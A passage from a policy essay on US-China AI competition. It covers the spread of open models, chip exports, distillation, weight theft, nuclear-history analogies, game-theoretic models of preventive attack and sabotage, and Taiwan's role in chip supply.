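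The real lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Hacking ability also jumped in the closed models of April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make the same jump. Kimi K3 had not made it by July, when the British and American institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

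A criminal doesn't need the best model. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, by reading security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

### Selling data centres to win allies

America's main offer to other countries is hardware. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, data centres and models, partly to make other countries less dependent on AI from American adversaries. Two months earlier, his administration had reached a preliminary deal that would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November 2025 it approved sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, allowing each to buy up to the equivalent of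 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips that were two generations older, so either company could train capable models of its own.

Officials who supported the Gulf deals argued that the region would otherwise turn to Huawei. The same worry appears in a July 2026 cable from Secretary of State Marco Rubio to American diplomats. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Rubio told them to promote American AI, discourage other countries from building rival systems from scratch, and counter talk of an American "kill switch". Customers want assurance that Washington can't turn off what they have bought, but making that assurance more reliable leaves Washington less able to respond if a customer misuses the technology.

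American officials can attach conditions to chip sales. The approvals for G42 and Humain came with security and reporting requirements, and American companies are to run much of the capacity in the Emirates. Such conditions give officials some control over the hardware, which is impossible with published model weights. If the United States and China agreed on common conditions, a buyer could no longer get looser ones by threatening to buy from the other country. China currently has few advanced chips to export, so such an agreement would have more effect in a few years than now.

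### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to companies short of computing power because they can use one expensive answer many times.

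Distillation is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House science office accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It claimed they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Asia Times. Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies of opening 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

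Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the American claims "utterly groundless" the next day. Chinese officials were less dismissive at a private meeting in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitment.

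The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms and data also mattered. The White House memorandum acknowledges that distilled models fall short of the originals. It also warns that their makers can remove security measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

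Capabilities gained through distillation reach third parties when a Chinese company publishes the resulting model. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis that traces their spread from a few Chinese laboratories to others through open releases. Companies elsewhere can also download these models. Newsday reports that the American maker of the coding tool Cursor based a product on a Moonshot model. An agreement between governments would not make distillation less profitable, but a limit on publishing dangerous models would keep most of the capabilities it transfers from spreading further.

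### Stolen weights and researchers who move

Both governments have spies with reason to steal model weights, and criminals might steal them too. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory to get them. A company in a hurry may put off defences that slow its own researchers. But a race can also make companies more careful, as when Anthropic moved engineers from products to security in April 2026. The best-known loss of weights so far was a leak that involved neither government. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. An agreement to slow down would not make models less worth stealing, but it would give laboratories more time to secure them.

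When people move, they take knowledge that was never written down. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In AI, most such moves are legal. The Emirates hired the head of their AI university from Carnegie Mellon, and in 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, an open reasoning model. It was a version of Alibaba's Qwen running on American chips, so the Emirates had drawn on technology from both rivals.

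Racing governments encourage researchers to move abroad by paying for foreign talent and by making some researchers feel unwelcome. They would keep moving for better pay even with an agreement on AI restraint. Xi has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, though few of the courses will teach anyone to build a frontier model.

### Atoms for Peace

The United States has previously spread a dangerous technology to win friends. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, offered other countries research reactors, fuel and training.

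In the spring of 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned his American counterpart that power reactors abroad would also produce material for bombs. But by January 1955 the Soviet Union was offering reactors to its own allies. Over the next decade or so the United States supplied research reactors to Iran, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, and the Soviet Union supplied them to Iraq and North Korea. All six countries worked on nuclear weapons at some time, though mostly with other equipment. The link was more direct in India, which took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers had also trained at American nuclear facilities.

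In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 to test whether such help generally leads to weapons. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help provides trained people and usable technology, which make a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to work. In related research, he found that suppliers tend to help their allies and their enemies' enemies, as one would expect if they are competing for influence.

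There are good objections to the finding:

- A government that already wants a bomb may seek civilian help as a first step. Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but secret intentions are hard to measure.
- Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, puts the blame on a much narrower kind of help, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. On this view most research reactors did little harm.
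- Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes attract inspectors, and they give a country more to lose from sanctions.

Kroenig's distinction applies well to AI. Selling access to a chatbot is like supplying a small research reactor, while publishing a model that can hack power companies is closer to supplying an enrichment plant. Miller's point applies less well, because a reactor stays where inspectors can find it and its owner needs more fuel, whereas someone who downloads a model needs nothing further from its supplier.

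The superpowers eventually changed course and worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They sponsored the 1968 treaty against it, and after India's test they met with five other suppliers in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports. Meanwhile, they kept adding warheads to their own arsenals.

### Hackers and terrorists as a shared enemy

Bessent named a similar aim for AI during the Beijing summit of May 2026. He said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Fudan University analysts thought he had chosen a threat both sides could acknowledge, rather than arguments about each other's armies. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue a few days later but spoke only generally about developing and governing AI. China had been more specific in 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative called for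 joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests why rivals might cooperate to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. His basic model of the race ends in mutual sabotage, and wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes make the race less stable. But cooperation becomes possible once he adds accumulating risks that threaten both sides, including proliferation.

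Neither government's policy matches the stated aim of keeping dangerous models from terrorists. A government can't do that if it lets companies release those models to everyone. Hajdari notes that China's reviews before release don't cover later changes to a model, which anyone with the weights can make. Graylin found in Shanghai that regulators paid comparatively little attention to chemical and biological misuse. The White House has a voluntary review of closed models for hacking risk, but it reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

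### Whether the capabilities would spread anyway

Hardware and algorithms improve whether or not governments race. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. Limits on publishing therefore wouldn't keep a capability from third parties forever, but they could delay its spread, and an extra year would give a hospital valuable time to replace its old software.

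A race can also slow the spread by making governments more secretive. In June 2026, for example, an order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. In 1946 the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and did not test its own until 1952. If Washington and Beijing came to see AI mainly as a weapon, they might spread less of it than they do now, when they are competing for customers.

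Some of the spread is good. People can run open models privately, adapt them and study their inner workings, which helps safety research. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that outsiders can find and fix the flaws in a model they can inspect. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both arguments are compatible with a rule that permits most open models and holds back only those unusually good at causing harm.

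### How much to charge to the mistake

Little of the spread so far comes from misjudging China. After talking to the heads of Chinese laboratories, Graylin concluded that the laboratories publish weights mainly for commercial reasons. Companies use distillation to save money, and researchers move for good salaries. Government rivalry matters more in the Gulf, because the US government has to approve the large chip sales and justifies them by competition with China. Even without that rivalry, Nvidia would want to sell the chips and the Emirates would want to buy them.

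Defenders lose more time to the race if the limit would have bound companies as well as governments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous hacking ability appears in a closed American model. Commercial competition alone would put it in an open model after seven months, and government rivalry shortens this to five. An agreement on publishing would have delayed it to fifteen. Defenders therefore lose two months compared with a limit on governments alone, and ten compared with the agreement on publishing.

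Beijing might have accepted such an agreement, since it is reportedly interested in restricting China's best models. But Chinese companies win customers by publishing their models, so Beijing would probably have wanted something in return, perhaps chips. Distrust of China is a weaker reason not to propose this rule than it is for other limits, because a company can't publish a model in secret. If China broke the rule, the United States would know within hours and could let its own companies publish again. A government that didn't propose the rule because it expected China to cheat would have made a serious mistake. But Washington also wants American open models to become the world's standard, and it might have avoided the rule for that reason even if it had trusted China.

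## Why a lead can invite preventive attack

Gaining a lead in an AI race can put a state in danger. A rival that expects to be at that state's mercy in a few years has a reason to take preventive action, which is sabotage, attack or war begun now to stop the leading state from becoming stronger later. In 1941 Japan's leaders knew that American industry was far larger than their own, but an American oil embargo was weakening them every month, and they attacked.

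### A promise the stronger side cannot make

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, because no court can hold a great power to its word. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced the problem to large, rapid shifts in power, which can cause war even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

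In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 1 in total, with a tenth of that value in the present and the rest in the future. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only 20% once the leader's advantage matures. War would cause the rival losses worth 0.15.

1. A war today is worth 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 to the rival.
2. A later war would be worth only 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. Once the leader is strong, it can keep the peace by conceding 5% of what is in dispute, and it has no reason to concede more.
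3. Since the future counts for nine tenths, that concession is worth 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.
4. Even if the leader gives up everything in dispute today, which is worth 0.1, peace comes to at most 0.145.
5. The rival therefore attacks, because 0.35 is more than 0.145.

War leaves both states worse off than a permanent even split would. If war also lowers the leader's payoff by 0.15, each state gets 0.35 from fighting, compared with 0.5 from the split. The leader would promise that split today, but the rival can see that the leader will do better by breaking the promise later.

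The result depends on how far the rival expects to fall behind.

| | A mutual limit keeps the odds even | Small lead | Large lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's chance of winning a later war | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| Share it could then insist on | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Most that peace can be worth to it | 0.415 | 0.37 | 0.145 |
| Value of fighting now | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Is there a bargain it would accept? | Yes | Yes | No |

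A willing rival would have accepted the limit in the first column. A state that builds a large lead over such a rival may end up more secure, but it risks a preventive attack while it builds that lead. An agreement could have given it security without that risk. An attack would also hide the mistake of racing, because the victim would take it as proof that the rival had always been hostile, much as in Jervis's spiral model.

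The mistake of racing causes the danger of a preventive attack only if an agreement with China would have prevented the American lead. If the agreement had left American companies free to compete with each other, and they had built the same lead that way, China would have had the same reason to attack.

With these numbers, a bargain is possible as long as the rival's later chance stays above about 43%. Even with the small lead, the leader would have to concede 80% of what is in dispute today to keep the peace. A slower shift is also safer. If the rival's chance fell from 50% to 20% in six equal steps, and the present always counted for a tenth of what remained, the leader could offer enough at every step to prevent war.

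The example assumes that a war would settle the dispute permanently. An attack that only delayed the leader's AI programme by a year or two would be worth less to the rival, unless the rival used that time to catch up.

### Attacking on suspicion

In the example, the rival knows that the shift is coming. *Known Unknowns* (Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, 2014) examines what happens when the rival can't be sure. It starts from the fact that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to arm. If everyone can see that decision, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from arming. If the state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to present the rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

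With the same numbers, the rival might need little evidence to attack. Suppose it suspects that the leader has a secret project that would cut the rival's chance to 20%, and that the odds would stay even without one. Peace is worth at most 0.145 to the rival if the project exists and 0.415 if it doesn't. Fighting is better once the rival thinks the project is more than about 24% likely. If rivals attacked whenever they were 25% sure, and their estimates were accurate, three out of four attacks would hit a state that had no secret project.

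Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that no longer existed. They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against targets that are not arming. This is discouraging for AI, because a foreign government can see a data centre from a satellite but not what an unreleased model inside it can do. Inspections under an agreement would make cheating harder and false alarms less likely.

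### RAND's study of preventive attack

The most detailed study of this danger in AI comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identify four variables that affect whether a state will attack:

- the expected shift in power, including how large and fast it will be and how long it will last;
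- how well the available kinds of attack would work;
- what they would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because war is coming anyway or because the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

The example above has numbers for the first three. The fourth is closely connected with mistaken racing, because a government that wrongly believes its rival will never hold back is also likely to overestimate the chance of conflict. This may make it more willing to attack as well as to race.

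Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits their variables, because a state that already has AGI knows what it would lose and may have better weapons, while a trailing state would have to risk war over a forecast. An American lead could therefore also endanger a China that was willing to accept restraint, since the United States might attack to preserve its monopoly.

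The leading state has considered such an attack before. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev, who showed no interest, about ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including American action against its programme. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study had argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risk of attacking. Officials who expected a much larger shift might have chosen to attack.

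RAND's conclusion about AI also depends on what leaders believe. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study as finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders need to understand how powerful AI may become, but that understanding may make them more tempted to attack.

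### Deterring a race with sabotage

If the threat of attack can deter a state from arming, it might also deter a state from racing. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a strategy based on this idea in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

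Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project, whether covertly or, in the extreme, by physical attack. This expectation deters every state from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They would combine this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and with continued economic and military competition.

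Three RAND researchers soon criticised the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr repeats the main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory, so the threat isn't credible. There is no obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence about the other side's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. A state might also reach superintelligence in time to use it to prevent the attack, and that possibility would give the state a reason to hurry.

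The RAND researchers' most serious objection is that MAIM would be unstable, because each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could start a war over a misunderstanding. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could win by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

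The credibility objection is stronger against a plan to destroy a whole industry than against a few acts of sabotage. A trailing state might also welcome an exchange of sabotage, since it has less to lose. But acts small enough to conceal would probably do limited damage. Another problem, given Debs and Monteiro's result, is that states will be more inclined to use sabotage on mere suspicion if it is as easy as Hendrycks and his co-authors think.

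In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" (quoted in Patell and Guest, *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026). This commitment problem is a good reason to prevent a lead from arising. But two states that both want restraint could prevent one by agreement, with inspectors to report on progress and rules about what counts as a breach. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, would keep military action as a last resort against clear and imminent threats from states that break agreed safety standards. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike, which is more likely when no such standards exist. MAIM is more useful against a rival that would refuse any agreement, and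 even then the threat has to be believable.

### What nuclear weapons would prevent

Fearon, who helped to develop the theory of the commitment problem, doubts that AI will cause the kind of shift in power that would lead to a major war. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only by enabling a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in real conditions, and the defender could keep adding decoys and other countermeasures. A nearly perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Nuclear weapons make even North Korea, with its tiny economy and about 7% of America's population, very dangerous to invade.

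If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival that falls behind in AI can still protect its survival, and its losses from war would be far greater than 0.15. Both make an all-out attack less likely. They matter less when the stakes are smaller, since an AI lead could still help a state take territory that the other side would not risk nuclear war to defend.

However, a rival might try something smaller than all-out war. According to Katzke and Futerman, a state that feared for its survival might judge that it could keep a limited attack on AI infrastructure from escalating, and prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, thinks that nuclear weapons discourage large attacks but that some sabotage is too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. Nobody, including the state that would have to respond, knows exactly where that threshold lies.

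In the example, raising the rival's cost of war from 0.15 to 0.4 can shift the danger from war to sabotage. A war today is then worth 0.10 to the rival. Peace can be worth the same, because the leader can concede everything today, though it will have no reason to concede anything later. Suppose sabotage costs 0.01 and has a 50% chance of keeping the odds at 50%. If it succeeds, the rival can later insist on 0.1. Sabotage is therefore worth 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.135, more than war or peace.

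Sabotage would normally do much less harm than war, so moving the danger in this way is still an improvement. But sabotage could draw in a government that had left AI to companies. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that Washington would take a more active role if China began sabotaging American AI. Each side might then retaliate until the dispute became a war.

Nuclear weapons also leave some danger in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to act. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He accepts that AI could temporarily make existing nuclear forces more vulnerable, and that protecting them could start a costly arms race.

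### Whether leaders expect a decisive lead

A rival will not start a war to prevent a lead that it doesn't think matters. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use is as important as having the best model. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case spying would serve them better than sabotage. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

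Mazarr thinks they would be right to expect gradual change. He predicts that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and that people will need years to turn its discoveries into products and weapons. If so, the shift would be more like the six small steps in the example than the single large one.

These beliefs lower the risk of both sabotage and war, because they weaken the reason for any preventive action. But they could change quickly, as Chinese officials' view of Mythos did in 2026.

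American advocates of racing also undermine this source of safety. Officials and executives justify the race by saying the winner will gain a decisive advantage, and people in Beijing can hear them. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power. China may therefore fear a lead held by private companies even if the US government has no plan to use it.

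Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that Washington has little influence over such claims compared with companies that want to impress investors. A government that took his advice would find the race harder to justify at home, because voters and legislators would hear less about what winning could bring.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

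AI progress is hard to observe, which can discourage an attack because leaders may hesitate to start a war when they can't tell whether the danger is one year away or ten. Mazarr's doubts about intelligence gathering support this view. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a few spies inside the leading project would give a rival a decent idea of the project's capabilities. Even so, Delaney expects greater uncertainty to increase the risk of war, because states find it harder to strike a bargain when they disagree about their relative strength.

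In Debs and Monteiro's theory, hiding progress is not reliable protection. Secrecy may save a real project from attack, but it also exposes states with no such project to suspicion, which may lead to mistaken attacks, and it weakens the threat of attack that might have deterred a race. Rendall and colleagues add that both sides could enter a war expecting to win because they had judged AI's effect on their forces differently.

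### The case for going faster

Sarah Kreps draws a different conclusion from this uncertainty. In her chapter of the same volume, she argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when states know that something important is coming but can't judge each other's capabilities or intentions. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises and see how a rival might interpret their actions.

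Suppose the uncertain period carries a 1% risk of war each year. The total risk is about 18% over twenty years and about 5% over five. But if hurrying raised the yearly risk to 4%, the total over five years would again be about 18%. Kreps is therefore right only if speed makes each year less than four times as dangerous. The commitment problem is a reason to doubt this, because a shift that the leader could offset in six slow steps can cause war if it happens all at once. Brundage also worries about speed, and expects competitors to neglect safety and security as they hurry.

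Kreps's argument assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, the amount of computing power in use and similar signs, which a race makes difficult. She admits that a state that is open while its rival hides its work may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might choose secrecy. Two willing rivals could agree to share this information, but in a race each has a reason to withhold it. The uncertain period might therefore be shorter but even more confusing.

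How much time she would expect hurrying to save also depends on when she thinks full AGI would arrive anyway. In 2025 she assumed it was 15 to 30 years away, far longer than many American developers expect. If they are right, hurrying could save less time.

### Making an attack less tempting

A state can also make an attack on its AI industry less likely to work. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets to AGI first. Mazarr would add better intelligence, enough investment to keep up, and formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress.

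Resilience lowers the risk of war and sabotage, and a government can improve it without trusting anyone. In the original example, if better protection cut the rival's chance of winning a war today from 50% to 25%, fighting would be worth only 0.10, and a bargain worth up to 0.145 would be possible. Mueller warns that protection is expensive and slows the work it protects, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Private companies may refuse to pay for protection unless they think the threat is real.

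Patell and Guest describe two obstacles for a leader trying to convince its rival that it would not use AI to threaten the rival's survival. A public promise is credible only if the leader would lose more by breaking it than it could gain from dominance, and those gains might be enormous. The people who made the promise may also leave office, or change their minds once they have the power to break it. Patell and Guest think such a promise would be very hard to make credible if an American lead were certain to be overwhelming.

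In practice, the rival would be uncertain about American capabilities and intentions, so a partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose the leader in the original example offers a permanent even split, and the rival thinks the leader will either keep its word or later concede only the minimum of 0.05. The rival will then prefer peace if it is more than about 63% confident that the leader will keep its word.

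China would still have to trust future American presidents a great deal. A mutual limit on AI development would require less trust, because it is easier for inspectors to check whether a state is building a dangerous system than for anyone to predict how a later government would use it.

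## Taiwan and the chip supply chain

A state could set back American AI without attacking the United States, because most of the chips that American laboratories use come from Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its own. China might fight for the island even without AI, so only the danger that the race adds should count against racing.

### Where AI chips come from

Nvidia and other American companies design the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates from 2024 factory capacity that Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, and 31% of less advanced ones. Older articles often give a higher share, such as the 92% for TSMC alone in Fortune (2023). Taiwan's share of AI chips is higher than 62%, because that figure also covers phone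 and PC processors, some of which Samsung and Intel make elsewhere. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) puts Taiwan's share of leading AI chips at "virtually all".

A packaging plant then has to join each processor to fast memory. TSMC calls its main method for AI chips CoWoS, and Nvidia takes about 60% of the capacity, according to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026). Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, describe how sugarcane fields in Chiayi county are becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases. *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that until Arizona can do this work, even chips from American fabs have to go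 to Taiwan before customers can use them.

The industry names chip generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The dates below come from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

| TSMC fab | Generation | Status |
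|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2 nm | In volume production since late 2025 |
| Taiwan, new fab in Tainan | 3 nm | Volume production due in early to mid-2027 |
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Volume production due in late 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2 nm and newer | Volume production due by 2030 |
| Arizona, fourth | – | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |
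| Arizona, fifth | – | Construction began on 4 December 2026, with no production date |
| Japan, second | 3 nm | Volume production due in 2028 |

TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, but it is also building 13 advanced chip and packaging fabs in Taiwan, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company starts each new generation in Taiwan, close to its researchers, and a Taiwanese rule known as N-2 restricts it from taking its newest processes abroad. The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and newer chips once the announced fabs are complete. Most of the rest would still be in Taiwan.

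The best stable process of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is roughly equal to the 7 nm generation that TSMC began mass-producing in 2018. Hart puts it one to two generations behind TSMC, which is about right for the 4 nm and 3 nm chips that AI data centres mostly use, but it is three generations behind TSMC's newest process. SMIC also struggles to make 7 nm-class chips in large numbers, because American controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

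### The argument that racing endangers Taiwan

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the AI race could give China a new reason to attack. Paul Triolo makes a similar argument in The Cairo Review, where he warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Leaders believe that AI will decide the balance of power.
2. The most capable AI depends on chips from Taiwan.
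3. The United States can get those chips and China can't.
4. Seizing, blockading or destroying the fabs would therefore hurt American AI more than Chinese AI.
5. A China that feared falling behind for good would have a reason to do so.

The first premise describes Washington better than Beijing. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said neither country could risk the other gaining a "decisive advantage". Chinese leaders, who would decide whether to attack, may still expect slower change.

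The second premise holds for now. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

The third is only partly true. American rules stop TSMC from making leading chips for China's largest technology companies, and Taiwan plans to align its own export rules with them, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). But Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which TSMC makes, and China has ordered few of them. China also still relies on Taiwan for chips for its cars and electronics.

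The fourth premise depends on how long the race lasts, because American companies would keep the chips they already own. Suppose the United States has ten times China's computing power, a war stops American growth, and China's computing power doubles every year. China would catch up in about 3.3 years. If wartime shortages slowed the doubling to every two years, catching up would take about 6.6 years. An attack on Taiwan would therefore do little to stop an American AGI that was only months away, since the chips to build it would already be in American data centres. An attack would make more sense in a long race, but a long race would also give China time to improve its own chips without a war.

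Bloomberg Economics estimates that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would reduce China's GDP by 8.9% and America's by 3.2%. Chinese leaders would choose a blockade for the sake of AI only if they valued the relative gain in computing power more than avoiding a deep recession at home.

### Invasion, blockade and crisis

If China invaded Taiwan to gain its fabs, it probably wouldn't capture them in working order. Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage to the fabs may be unavoidable, because many military targets are close to economic ones. Cyberattacks could cut off their utilities, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. The fabs also need foreign machines, parts and chemicals, and Washington might extend its export controls to the island even after a peaceful unification. Disabling the fabs would be enough if China only wanted to deny the chips to America, but it could do that without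 landing an army.

A blockade could cut off the chip supply with fewer military losses than an invasion. China might begin by requiring ships to pass a customs inspection. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes other steps short of invasion, such as harassing cargo ships or seizing an outlying island. Taiwan is vulnerable to a blockade because it imports most of its energy. In April 2026, during a crisis in the Middle East, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas "through at least May".

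Bloomberg Economics expects that a full blockade would exhaust chip inventories within weeks, and that idle fabs could take months to resume exports. It still considers a full blockade unlikely, because China would risk a war without being sure of gaining the island. A smaller operation would affect AI less. In one scenario from the German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, China tries to quarantine the main ports for several weeks and American warships escort merchant ships through without incident. An interruption that short would have little effect on American laboratories.

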